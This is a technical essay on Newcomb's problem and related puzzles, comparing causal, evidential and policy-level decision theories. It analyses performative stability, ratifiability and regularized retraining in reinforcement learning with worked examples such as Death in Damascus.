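If the goal is performative value, Newcomb's problem is easy, because a policy of taking one box earns 10 and a policy of taking both earns 5. Yet many philosophers think that a rational agent takes both. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, cited in Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

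Nozick presented the puzzle in 1969 as a conflict between two principles of choice. Under the dominance principle, an agent should take an action that is better in every state of the world, provided the action can't affect which state holds. Both boxes together always contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, so this principle favours taking both. Under the principle of expected utility, an agent weights each outcome by its probability given the action. If the predictor gets 90% of choices right, one-boxers average 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and two-boxers average 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000.

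Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes the two main theories of rational choice as versions of one formula. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ_w cr(w : a) u(w),

where w ranges over the ways the world might be and u(w) is how much the agent values each. In *evidential* decision theory, cr(w : a) is the probability of w given that the agent takes a, so the action counts as evidence about what is in the box. In *causal* decision theory it is, roughly, the probability that w would come about if the agent took a, with everything outside the action's influence held fixed. If c is the agent's probability that the opaque box is full, the causal values are $1,000,000c for one box and $1,000,000c + $1,000 for both.

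### The prediction is already made

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) is an early statement of the causal view. It starts from the idea that someone weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if they performed it. Taking both boxes would bring $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the opaque box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. A friend who could see inside the box would therefore advise taking both in either case.

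The argument depends on what "would happen" means. "If I took both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it" sounds true of a reliable predictor, and on that reading a one-boxer who switched would lose nearly everything. Gibbard and Harper don't allow such reasoning from an action back to its past. *Two-boxing is irrational* doubts that ordinary English forbids it. Suppose someone who insists on eight hours' sleep got up at eight this morning. It seems true that if they had got up at six, they would have gone to bed at ten instead of midnight. The paper grants that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate the reading they want. But this only settles what causal expected utility means, and a one-boxer can still ask why a rational agent should maximize it.

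### Why two-boxers end up poorer

One-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart. Lewis (1981), a two-boxer, answers in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it was already absent when they chose. In his view, the predictor had reserved the million for irrational one-boxers, whom he calls "pre-rewarded" because their choice doesn't cause the reward.

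This point has some merit, since paying people to add badly would not change the rules of arithmetic. But whether a sum is correct doesn't depend on the prize, while a theory of rational choice is supposed to be about getting what one wants.

Lewis then asks whether one-boxers must at least accept that a good enough predictor can make any kind of rationality unprofitable. Suppose the predictor announces that it will now put the million in the box only for people it expects to choose irrationally by evidential standards.

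- If one-boxing is the irrational choice, one-boxers find a million and two-boxers don't. But then one-boxing is rational by evidential standards.
- If two-boxing is the irrational choice, two-boxers find the million and also get the thousand, which makes two-boxing rational.
- If the two are tied, neither is irrational and nobody ever finds a million. Two-boxing is then better by $1,000, so they aren't tied.

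A predictor can openly penalize causal rationality, but it can penalize evidential rationality only by surprise, because announcing that penalty is self-contradictory in every case. Lewis regretfully calls the dispute a standoff because both sides can consistently maintain their views on whether two-boxers' poverty proves anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* is more critical of two-boxers, and describes evidential theorists taking Caribbean vacations while causal theorists struggle for tenure.

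### Ratifiability as a norm

Richard Jeffrey, who developed the best-known version of evidential theory, also came to think that one should take both boxes. According to *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms, 1990), problems like Newcomb's convinced Jeffrey that the best choice doesn't always have the highest evidential expected utility. But Jeffrey didn't want to add causes to the theory because, according to the biographical entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, he considered their absence one of its main virtues.

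Jeffrey instead added the maxim that one should make decisions one can ratify after making them (Rabinowicz, 2012, *Ratifiability and stability*). The agent imagines having decided, then compares the actions again. If it has decided to take one box, the predictor has very probably filled that box, and taking both would bring $1,000 more. The agent would want to change its decision, so the decision isn't ratifiable. If it has decided to take both, that box is probably empty, and taking both is still better by $1,000, so the decision is ratifiable. The comparison makes sense only if there is a gap between deciding and acting, like the one between a policy and the action drawn from it.

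The maxim is most attractive when the predictor is an opponent. Bell and colleagues note that in a zero-sum game against an opponent who sees the agent's policy and plays a best reply, a policy can be ratifiable only if it secures the highest guaranteed payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, that means playing each move with equal probability, which is also what an agent judged by its earnings should do. A practical argument for the maxim is that an agent with an unratifiable plan has a reason to abandon it at the last moment, and a predictor who knows this may not trust the plan.

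In Newcomb's problem, though, the maxim excludes the policy that earns the most. Jeffrey later lost confidence in the maxim and eventually argued that Newcomb problems are not real decisions, because people with so much evidence about how their actions correlate with the state of the world can't see themselves as choosing freely. Philosophers still disagree about whether a rational choice must be ratifiable.

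### When an action is no longer news

Evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing only if the action gives the agent new evidence about what is in the box. An old defence of the theory holds that an agent who can examine its own beliefs and desires may already have all the evidence its action would provide, in which case evidential and causal theory agree. Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that some realistic models of deliberation lead to this agreement.

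If the predictor reads the policy, the point is easy to check. Suppose an agent knows that it takes one box with probability 0.9, so that the smaller opaque box, worth 10 when full, is full with probability 0.9. Seeing which action it draws tells the agent nothing more about the box. Even by evidential standards one-boxing is then worth 9 and two-boxing 14. So to recommend one-boxing here, an evidential theorist has to compare policies:

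| Probability of one-boxing | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |

Two-boxing is better by 5 within each row, but policies that one-box more often have higher values in the last column. Someone who takes the policy as given and chooses an action can only compare actions within one row, while someone who chooses a policy can choose among the rows.

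Meacham discusses two cases that separate evidential theory from policy-level theory by giving the agent information before it acts. In the first, from Gibbard and Harper, both boxes are transparent. Once the agent sees the contents, its action is no longer evidence about them, so evidential theorists, like causal theorists, take both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves them with $1,000, while an agent that takes one box whatever it sees gets the million.

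The second case comes from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. An evidential theorist always bets on the Red Sox, because given either prediction that bet wins more or loses less, and so loses an average of $7 over the ten games. A causal theorist ignores the predictor, always bets on the Yankees and gains an average of $7.

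Here the evidential theorist has to explain why their agent ends up with less money. An agent that compared the two policies before the series would choose to bet on the Yankees, and one that compared policies before a transparent Newcomb's problem would choose one-boxing. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, notes that a few decision theorists consider this discrepancy between choosing actions and choosing policies crucial, and think that a proper theory should be about choosing policies. Functional decision theory, which *FDT in an evolutionary environment* compares with the causal and evidential theories, is one such theory. Roughly, its agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would be best, given that the predictor has modelled the same procedure.

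If both boxes are transparent, the policy-level view requires an agent that sees a million dollars in one and a thousand in the other to take only the million. That is hard to defend as a choice made at that moment. A defender of the view has to argue that an agent disposed to take the thousand as well would probably not be seeing a million.

### Binding oneself in advance

Causal reasoners can also favour one-boxing if they can irrevocably commit to it before the predictor makes its prediction. The commitment then causes the predictor to fill the box, so the agent gives up $1,000 and gains $1,000,000. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Can you control the past* describes two convinced causal theorists who agree that they should take both boxes if the problem catches them by surprise, but precommit to one if they get the chance. One of them wonders why they shouldn't precommit now,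 in case they ever meet such a predictor. Simply deciding might be enough, since the predictor has access to their decision procedure.

Whether deciding on a plan is enough to bind oneself to it depends on what binding is. Meacham distinguishes an extra act that settles what one will do later from the willpower to carry out a plan. Willpower doesn't help a causal theorist, because the planned action will be wrong by causal theory when the time comes. A causal theorist needs something that removes the later choice, such as a machine that will pick up only one box.

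Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended standard decision theory by arguing that if a theory leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves, the inability is at fault, not the theory. Meacham finds that this principle favours evidential theory. An evidential theorist who can bind will commit to one-boxing before seeing the transparent boxes, and to betting on the Yankees before the series starts, so neither case counts against the theory. But if the predictor made its prediction before the agent was born, no commitment can influence it, so even a causal theorist who can bind takes both boxes and gets only $1,000.

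Meacham rejects the principle. Without it, neither evidential nor causal decision theory always recommends itself. An evidential theorist who expects to face transparent boxes would rather be someone who takes only one box whatever they see. Causal theorists have trouble when Satan offers Eve infinitely many slices of an apple and God will expel her from Eden if she accepts infinitely many. Each slice is worth eating whatever she does about the others, so she eats them all and is expelled. By causal standards, she would do better with a rule that made her stop after the first 100.

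A developer usually deploys a policy before the environment responds, so the choice of policy causes the response. A developer who believes in causal decision theory therefore has an ordinary causal reason to deploy a one-boxer, even if they think a person standing in front of the boxes should take both. Oesterheld remarks that someone convinced of either causal or evidential decision theory might not want an AI to follow it. The dispute between the two theories matters again if the prediction is made before anyone can influence it, or if the deployed system reconsiders its policy when it acts.

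### Scoring a choice

How designers reward an AI can also influence which decision theory its behavior fits. Oesterheld considers an agent that tries to maximize a score from an overseer, who aims to score the agent by how well things have gone. Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate and the sums are the original ones.

If the overseer sees how much money the agent made, the score reflects that amount, and the agent's own decision theory determines its choice. An evidential agent takes one box and a causal agent takes both. If the money instead goes into something useful that the overseer can't observe, the overseer sees only the choice and has to estimate the result. An overseer who uses ordinary conditional probabilities will score one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. Both kinds of agent will then take one box, because the action itself causes the score.

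An overseer who believes in causal decision theory agrees that 900,000 and 101,000 are the most accurate estimates once the agent has acted. To get an agent that takes both boxes, they would have to give scores they know to be inaccurate. Oesterheld assumes that the agent already has a model of its situation, so these results concern incentives rather than what an agent would learn from experience.

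### Learners that value whole policies

A value-based learner estimates the two middle columns of the table above, so it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A learner can instead estimate the last column by assigning a value to whatever it chooses, and it then ends up with the choice that has the highest evidential expected utility. Bell and colleagues describe this as the more common approach in earlier work on learning in Newcomb-like problems.

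Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, derive this result from an evolutionary model. Predictors meet randomly drawn players and can see each player's type. One type takes its own predictability into account when it calculates expected utility, so it takes one box. The other type ignores its predictability and takes both. Evolution favours the first type. If one-boxers get 10 and two-boxers get 5, and offspring are proportional to payoff, the ratio of one-boxers to two-boxers would double every generation. One-boxers who started as 1% of the population would be a majority after seven generations and over 99% after fourteen. This doesn't require an effect on the past, because the type exists before the prediction. Nor does any individual have to learn, because selection changes the mix of types.

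An individual learner can reach the same end with a very simple rule. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) considers an agent that repeats choices that were followed by high rewards in similar problems. The average reward after a choice estimates the expected reward given that choice, which is what evidential decision theory maximizes. Oesterheld calls the result trivial to prove. The agent doesn't estimate how much the second box would have added in a round when it took only one, and it couldn't learn this from its experience.

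However, whether the agent should move towards one-boxing or two-boxing depends on whether it evaluates policies or actions. Suppose it spends equally long periods with each of the three policies in the table, while the predictor reads the policy. If it averages its rewards by policy, it gets 5.5, 7.5 and 9.5, and should move towards one-boxing. If it averages the same rewards from the same rounds by action, it gets about 7.1 for one-boxing and about 7.9 for two-boxing, and should move towards two-boxing.

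Keeping a separate average for every policy quickly becomes impractical. With ten states and four actions, there are 40 action values to learn but 4^10 = 1,048,576 policies, even without counting randomized ones. The zeroth-order Frank-Wolfe algorithm reduces the work by testing only policies close to the current one. Bell and colleagues point to another possibility, which Harb and colleagues studied in ordinary environments in 2020. The learner trains a function that takes a description of a policy and predicts its expected reward. This *policy-evaluation function* can estimate the value of policies nobody has tried.

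In Newcomb's problem, the average earnings of two policies can be enough to predict those of a third. If policies that one-box with probability p = 0.2 and p = 0.6 earn 6 and 8 on average, a straight line through these points correctly predicts 10 at p = 1. But this prediction can fail when earnings are not linear in p. If the predictor instead fills the box whenever p is at least 1/2, the same two policies earn 4 and 12, and the line predicts 20 at p = 1, where the true value is 10. Bell and colleagues think that functions that estimate a policy's value from its action probabilities avoid the problems of value-based learners in principle, but leave open whether they are practical.

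### Hypotheses that have to keep their promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) take another route to one-boxing in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. They want a standard of rationality for agents that have limited computing power and may face problems that depend on their own choices. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a sure 1/2 and an option that pays 1 only if the agent's program chooses the sure 1/2. An agent that knew the value of both options would also know its own choice, and would then want to choose differently. No agent can be perfectly informed and choose optimally here, so Oesterheld and colleagues ask what an agent should learn over many rounds.

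Their agent chooses an option in each round and estimates its reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it, and the total by which the rewards fall short of its promises must grow without limit.

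Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids up to the reward it promises, but no more than its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round. The allowances shrink towards zero, but their sum for each hypothesis grows without limit, so a hypothesis that has failed can eventually be tested again.

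In Newcomb's problem, suppose the rewards are scaled so that 15 becomes 1. One hypothesis recommends one box and promises 2/3, another recommends both and promises 1, and each starts with a wealth of 1. The second hypothesis bids 1 and wins the first round. The predictor foresees that the agent will take both boxes, so the reward is only 1/3, and the hypothesis has 1/3 left. The first hypothesis then wins with a bid of 2/3 and receives 2/3, so it can keep doing this indefinitely. The second has to save up its allowance before it can outbid the first again, and it loses about 1/3 each time it does. Over time, the share of rounds in which the agent takes one box approaches 100%.

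A value-based learner that mostly one-boxes usually gets 15 when it explores by taking both boxes. But the predictor foresees the auction agent's tests, so promises of 15 for taking both always fail. More generally, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option guarantees a given reward whenever the agent takes it, the agent will earn at least that much on average in the long run, provided it can identify the option and calculate the guarantee efficiently. They prove a similar result for random rewards with a known mean, which would apply to predictors that make unpredictable mistakes.

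Machine learning usually judges an agent by its *regret*, the gap between what it earned and what it could have earned by choosing differently. By that standard the one-boxer does badly, since it passes up 5 in every round. Oesterheld and colleagues object that minimizing regret can mean minimizing the reward the agent gets. Their standard uses only rewards that the agent receives. Two agents that meet it can even learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although they could also learn to do much worse. These results concern the long run, so an agent could meet the standard and still choose badly for any finite number of rounds.

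### An agent that already knows the problem

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tests an agent that chooses among policies directly. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision for agents whose models of the world may all be wrong. Where the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities, it considers a set of possibilities and chooses the policy with the best worst case. The payoffs in the Newcomb experiment were:

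| | Predicted to take one box | Predicted to take both |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 10 | 0 |
| Takes both | 11 | 1 |

If the predictor has accuracy α, a policy that one-boxes with probability p has an expected reward of

10[p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p).

The expected reward changes at a rate of 20α − 11 as p increases, so one-boxing is best only when α is above 0.55. At α = 0.55, every policy earns 5.5. At α = 0.9, always taking one box earns 9 and always taking both earns 2.

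The agent chose correctly on both sides of the threshold, but it was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so its success shows planning with a correct model, not learning. The worst-case reasoning also made no difference, because there was only one model to consider. Any agent that knew the same formula and compared policies by ordinary expected reward would have made the same choices.

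The abstract describes the agent as outperforming classical decision theory agents on this problem, but the results include no simulation of a causal or evidential agent. The paper instead argues that a causal agent would take both boxes, and that an evidential agent would take one for the wrong reason, because it misunderstands what causes what. The agents do learn in other experiments in the paper, but those use slot-machine problems with no predictor.

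An agent without this information would have to learn how accurate the predictor is, which could take many rounds if the accuracy is near the threshold. At α = 0.6, one-boxing earns 6 on average and two-boxing earns 5, but the reward in a single round typically differs from its average by about 5. An agent that tried each policy separately would need roughly 200 rounds of each to tell with reasonable confidence which was better.

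## Whether stable and ratifiable policies are the same

Performative stability and strong ratifiability agree in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is the only policy that satisfies either condition. Neither Mandal and colleagues nor Bell and colleagues compare the two conditions, but their definitions imply that they agree whenever the policy reaches every state. They can disagree about states the policy never enters. These states matter more here than in an ordinary environment, because other people may respond to what the policy would do there.

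### From one definition to the other

Both conditions hold the environment fixed. Bell and colleagues' action value q_π(s, a) is the ordinary action value of π in M(π). Basu and colleagues define their "performative Q-value" in the same way.

To get from action values to the value of a whole policy, one can use an identity that Mandal takes from ordinary reinforcement learning. Let d(s) be the discounted number of times that a rival policy π' visits state s in M(π). Then

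V(π'; π) − V(π; π) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a [π'(a | s) − π(a | s)] q_π(s, a).

The inner sum is what the agent would gain by following π' for one step in state s and then returning to π. The identity adds these one-step gains over the states that the rival visits.

If π is strongly ratifiable in every state, it uses only the best actions in each one, so none of the inner sums can be positive. No other policy can then do better in M(π), so π is performatively stable. This is the policy improvement theorem of ordinary reinforcement learning, applied to the induced environment.

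Now suppose π is stable and reaches state s, where it sometimes takes an action a whose value is δ below the best. Consider a second policy that matches π in every other state but always takes the best action in s. It would reach s for the first time exactly as π does, so d(s) is positive, and it would gain at least d(s) × π(a | s) × δ, which contradicts the stability of π. A stable policy is therefore strongly ratifiable in every state it reaches.

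Stability and ratifiability are the same condition when there is only one state, as in Newcomb's problem, Death in Damascus and the Coordination Game. They are also equivalent if every state is a possible starting state. Weak ratifiability is not enough for stability, since one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is weakly ratifiable but not stable.

Stable and ratifiable reports are also the same in forecasting. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) studies a forecaster who reports a probability p, after which the event has probability f(p). The scoring rule is strictly proper, meaning that for any fixed true probability, reporting that probability earns the highest expected score. With f(p) held fixed, the best report is f(p), so a report is stable exactly when p = f(p), which makes it honest. Such a report is also ratifiable, because a forecaster who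 has settled on it has no reason to change it. But the paper proves that if f is a smooth function drawn at random, then under some technical conditions the probability that a report strictly between 0 and 1 is both honest and optimal is zero.

### States the policy never enters

A small example shows that the conditions differ. A car can take the ring road, which earns 1 and ends the trip, or drive through town, which earns nothing until the car reaches a junction. There, waiting earns w and pushing in earns 0. The discount factor is 0.9. The car's policy is to take the ring road and to push in if it ever reaches the junction.

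At the start, taking the ring road has an action value of 1, and taking the town route has a value of 0 because the car would then push in. The policy is therefore ratifiable in the states it visits, whatever the value of w. A policy that drove through town and waited would earn 0.9w.

| Reward for waiting, w | Ratifiable where it goes | Stable | Ratifiable in every state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | no | no |
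| 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 0 | yes | yes | yes |

When w is 2, the rival earns 1.8, but changing only one of the two choices gains nothing. Mandal would call the policy locally stable, because it cannot be improved in the states it visits. Mandal proves that, for a single policy, local stability is equivalent to being a stationary point of the value in M(π), meaning that no small change to the policy raises the value to first order.

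When w is 1, the policy is stable even though the car would act badly at the junction. In an ordinary environment this flaw is harmless, because the designer could make the car wait there without affecting anything else. If the environment responds to the policy, correcting a choice the car never makes can change what happens on every trip.

Suppose the car would give way with probability y if another driver cut in, and other drivers, who know this, cut in with probability y. An undisturbed trip earns 10. If someone cuts in, giving way earns 6 and refusing earns 0. The performative value is then

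10(1 − y) + 6y².

If the car never gives way, nobody cuts in and it earns 10. This policy is performatively optimal, and it is also stable because every policy earns 10 in an environment where nobody cuts in. But it isn't ratifiable in the state where someone has cut in, since giving way would be better there. The only policy that is ratifiable in every state is to always give way, so others cut in on every trip and the car earns 6.

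Game theory draws the same distinction between a Nash equilibrium, which can depend on a threat that nobody would want to carry out, and a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which can't. If even one driver in a thousand cut in by mistake, the car would sometimes have to carry out its threat. Refusing to give way would then no longer be stable, although it would still be the best policy.

Bell and colleagues proved that a value-based learner that keeps trying every action in every state can converge only to a policy that is strongly ratifiable everywhere, and therefore performatively stable. The learner could converge to giving way but not to the threat.

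For mixtures of policies, stability and ratifiability can differ even when every policy visits every state. In Mandal's two-checkpoint example, an equal mixture of two policies very close to a coin flip, tilted in opposite directions, makes each action safe half the time. Suppose success is worth 1 and there is no discounting. A rival that always picks the first action gains 1/4 at the first checkpoint and 1/2 at the second when that action is safe, and loses the same amounts when it is fatal. The deployed policies reach the second checkpoint half the time in both environments, so the gains and losses cancel when weighted by their visits. But the rival always reaches the second checkpoint when the first action is safe and never when it is fatal, so its average gain is 1/4. For a single policy that is ratifiable everywhere, no change of action gives a gain at any state, so the total can't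 be positive whichever policy's visits supply the weights.

### Whether randomness rules out an equilibrium

In Bell and colleagues' model, the policy fixes the probabilities of the next state and the reward, so each policy π induces exactly one environment, M(π). Bell and colleagues call their transition and reward functions nondeterministic, but they mean only that the next state and the reward are random, as in almost any Markov decision process. This wording may have led Mandal and colleagues to think that the model had no notion of equilibrium because its environment depends on the policy "non-deterministically".

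In Mandal and colleagues' gridworld, the followers intervene at random, but the principal averages over their choices to obtain its transition probabilities. The paper treats these probabilities as an ordinary function of the policy.

The objection doesn't apply to Bell and colleagues' model, because in that model no random event permanently determines which environment a policy leads to. It would apply if, for example, local drivers became either tolerant or hostile by chance after a company deployed its cars, and then stayed that way. The same policy could then lead to two different environments, and M(π) would not be well defined.

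Bell and colleagues also point out that if the agent plays a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, the policy is ratifiable exactly when both players using it is a Nash equilibrium. Since a strongly ratifiable policy is performatively stable, their existence theorem for continuous processes shows that the equilibrium Mandal and colleagues thought was missing does exist. Basu and colleagues repeat the word "non-deterministically" but don't conclude from it that there is no equilibrium.

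### Two proofs that a solution exists

Both papers apply Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to sets of best replies, which must be convex and must not jump as the candidate solution changes.

The papers differ in what they count as a candidate. Mandal and colleagues use occupancy measures, because averaging two policies that are optimal from one starting point can produce a bad policy, as with the two drivers who take different roads. The average of two optimal occupancy measures is always optimal, because it satisfies the same linear constraints and has the same total reward.

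Bell and colleagues can keep policies as candidates because they count a policy as a best reply only if it chooses well in every state. This stricter requirement excludes both drivers. It also makes the proof easier and the result stronger, since the result guarantees a policy that is good even in states it never reaches.

Continuity ensures that a limit of best replies is a best reply to the limiting policy. In Bell and colleagues' proof, suppose that a sequence of policies approaches π, and that their best replies approach a policy λ. Any action that λ uses must also appear in the best replies late in the sequence. So λ is a best reply to those late policies, and if rewards and transitions change continuously, it is also a best reply to π. This last step fails if Death always goes to the likelier city. Mandal and colleagues get the corresponding property from their sensitivity assumption,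 which supplies the continuity, and Berge's maximum theorem, a standard result about how the solutions of an optimization problem change with its inputs. The sensitivities can be any size here, although repeated retraining needs them to be small relative to the penalty.

However, Mandal and colleagues measure sensitivity by changes in the occupancy measure. This is more restrictive than it looks, because the rarer a situation is, the less the environment is allowed to respond to the policy's behavior in it. Suppose the expected number of times other drivers cut in on a car is 0.001. The occupancy measures of always giving way and never giving way then differ by only about 0.0014. With a sensitivity of 1, the transition probabilities can differ by at most that much in total, even if other drivers care a great deal about what the car would do.

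Taken literally, the assumption is even stricter. The existence proof uses every nonnegative occupancy measure with the right total, including those that put almost no weight on a given state. One can therefore change the policy one state at a time while barely changing the occupancy measure. If the sensitivity assumption held on this whole set and there were two or more states, the environment couldn't depend on the policy at all.

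The proof is easy to repair if every state is a possible starting state. Each state s then gets at least ρ(s) visits, so the proof can exclude occupancy measures that give any state fewer. Among those that remain, a small change in occupancy means a small change in the policy, so the proof only requires the environment to respond continuously to the policy. Bell and colleagues' theorem doesn't require every state to be a possible starting state. Together with the derivation above, it implies that a performatively stable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions are continuous in the policy.

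The threat never to give way also shows that a stable policy need not correspond to a stable occupancy measure. If nobody ever cuts in on the car, Mandal and colleagues' rule for unvisited states makes the policy recovered from the occupancy measure give way half the time instead of never. Other drivers would then cut in on half the trips, making the original occupancy measure impossible.

### A fixed environment or a moving one

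Even where stability and ratifiability pick out the same policy, retraining and softmax learning can behave very differently. In asymmetric Death in Damascus, the stable policy goes to Aleppo with probability 2/3. Retraining without a penalty never settles unless it starts at that policy. Instead, it alternates forever between always going to one city and always going to the other, earning 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, for an average of 2.5. The softmax learners whose temperature fell slowly enough reliably reached the stable policy, which earns about 6.67.

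In Newcomb's problem, retraining reaches the stable policy and earns 5, while an ε-greedy learner that starts out mostly one-boxing can average close to 10. Retraining compares both actions in the same environment, where two-boxing always pays 5 more. The ε-greedy learner estimates the two actions' values from different mixtures of environments. Most of its one-boxing rewards came when the predictor expected one-boxing, while many of its two-boxing rewards came when the predictor expected two-boxing.

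A slow predictor would make the learner behave more like retraining. Suppose the predictor reads the policy only once every 10,000 rounds, and the learner uses a constant learning rate, so it gradually forgets old rewards. Between readings, the learner faces a fixed environment and has time to learn that two-boxing earns more. It then earns nearly 15 a round until the next reading, and about 5 after that.

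## What regularization gains and what it costs

Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the penalty is strong enough. A developer who relies on this result also needs to know how much the penalty reduces reward and how close the final policy comes to the best one. Both can be calculated exactly when there is one state and two actions.

Set the discount factor to zero and let p be the probability of the first action. The penalty is then (λ/2)(p² + (1 − p)²), as in the Coordination Game. If the actions currently pay r₁ and r₂, the best reply is

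p = 1/2 + (r₁ − r₂)/(2λ),

or 0 or 1 if this falls outside the possible range. A larger λ keeps p closer to 1/2.

### Death in Damascus with a penalty

In the symmetric version, if the policy stays with probability p, the expected reward is 10(1 − p) for staying and 10p for fleeing. Unless plain retraining starts at p = 1/2, it ends up alternating between always staying and always fleeing. Death is then always in the city the man chooses, so the man's reward is 0.

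With the penalty, the next policy is

p_{t+1} = 1/2 − (10/λ)(p_t − 1/2).

For λ = 20 and a start at 1, this gives 1, 0.25, 0.625, 0.4375, 0.531 and so on, with the distance to 1/2 halving each time. At λ = 10 the policy alternates between p and 1 − p forever, and below 10 the swings grow until the policy flips between the two cities again. Any λ above 10 leads to 1/2, where the man earns 5, the most any policy can earn. The penalty doesn't lower his earnings here because it happens to favour the best policy.

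The asymmetric version, in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5, removes this coincidence. If a is the probability of going to Aleppo, the next policy is

a_{t+1} = 1/2 + (10 − 15a_t)/(2λ).

Each round of retraining multiplies the error by at most 7.5/λ, so retraining converges from any starting point when λ is above 7.5. But it converges to (10 + λ)/(15 + 2λ) instead of 2/3.

| λ | Rounds to remove 99% of the error | Limit for Aleppo | Reward at the limit |
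|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 72 | 0.581 | 6.56 |
| 10 | 17 | 0.571 | 6.53 |
| 15 | 7 | 0.556 | 6.48 |
| 30 | 4 | 0.533 | 6.40 |

The best possible reward is 6.67, and even an infinitely strong penalty, which would force a coin flip, leaves 6.25. Plain retraining averages 2.5. The penalty is therefore well worth using here, and a developer who sets it somewhat too high loses little. Setting it slightly too low is worse, because at λ = 7 the policy alternates between 1 and 0.14 and the reward averages about 3.8.

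The penalty also separates the stable and optimal policies, which coincide without it. At λ = 10, the policy with the highest penalized performative value goes to Aleppo with probability 0.6 and earns 6.60. Counting Death's response doubles the slope of the reward, from 10 − 15a to 20 − 30a, so the same penalty has half as much influence on the optimal policy as on the stable one.

### Newcomb's problem with a penalty

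Two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing whatever the predictor expects, so the same policy is the best reply to every environment. If λ is at least 5, this policy one-boxes with probability 1/2 − 5/(2λ), and if λ is smaller, it always two-boxes. Retraining reaches this policy in one round for any λ, including zero. When λ is at least 5, the policy with the highest penalized performative value one-boxes with probability 1/2 + 5/(2λ).

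| λ | Regularized stable policy: one-boxing | Its reward | Regularized optimum: one-boxing | Its reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 6.25 | 0.75 | 8.75 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 7.25 | 0.55 | 7.75 |
| 240 | 0.490 | 7.45 | 0.510 | 7.55 |

The gap in reward between the two policies is 25/λ, so a strong penalty almost closes it. But as the penalty grows, both policies approach the coin flip, which earns 7.5 and which a developer could use without collecting any data. Always one-boxing earns 10. In the last row, the stable policy earns 2.55 less than that, so the 0.1 gap between the two policies greatly understates the loss.

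In Newcomb's problem, the stable policy earns more with the penalty than without it, because the penalty keeps some probability on one-boxing and the predictor rewards that. A developer who raises λ only until retraining settles would never discover this, because retraining already settles at λ = 0, on a policy that earns 5.

The two problems depend on different features of how the rewards respond to the policy. Suppose raising p changes the first action's reward at a rate b₁ and the second's at a rate b₂. Each round of retraining multiplies errors by |b₁ − b₂|/(2λ), so retraining overreacts when the difference between the rewards changes a lot with p. Retraining also leaves out the average pb₁ + (1 − p)b₂, which is the rate at which the response changes the policy's expected reward.

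In symmetric Death in Damascus the rates are −10 and +10. Their large difference makes plain retraining unstable, but their average at the coin flip is zero, so ignoring the average does no harm. In Newcomb's problem both rates are +10. Their difference is zero, so retraining does not overreact, but it ignores an average of 10. A penalty corrects overreaction, but it gives the learner no information that one-boxing improves the environment.

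### How much penalty is enough

Theorem 1 of Mandal and colleagues requires λ to exceed 24ε_r when there is one state and no discounting. The sensitivity ε_r is 10 in both Newcomb's problem and symmetric Death in Damascus, which gives a threshold of 240. In asymmetric Death in Damascus, ε_r is about 7.9 and the threshold is about 190. These thresholds are sufficient but not necessary, since retraining needs no penalty in Newcomb's problem, a λ just over 10 in symmetric Death in Damascus, and a λ just over 7.5 in the asymmetric version.

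With one state, the threshold is much lower, and any λ above ε_r is enough. The set of possible occupancy measures is convex and never changes, and the best reply is the point in that set closest to r/λ, where r is the vector of current rewards. Projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them further apart. So if the deployed occupancy measure moves by a distance x, the rewards move by at most ε_r x, and the best reply moves by at most (ε_r/λ)x, which is less than x when λ > ε_r.

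This bound is exact for symmetric Death in Damascus but still too conservative for Newcomb's problem, because ε_r includes every change in the rewards, even one that raises both actions' rewards equally and so doesn't affect the choice between them.

The later theorem of Mandal and Radanović narrows the difference. Its regularization threshold for Newcomb's problem is 31.25. At that strength, the regularized stable policy one-boxes with probability 0.42 and earns 7.1, while the regularized optimum earns 7.9.

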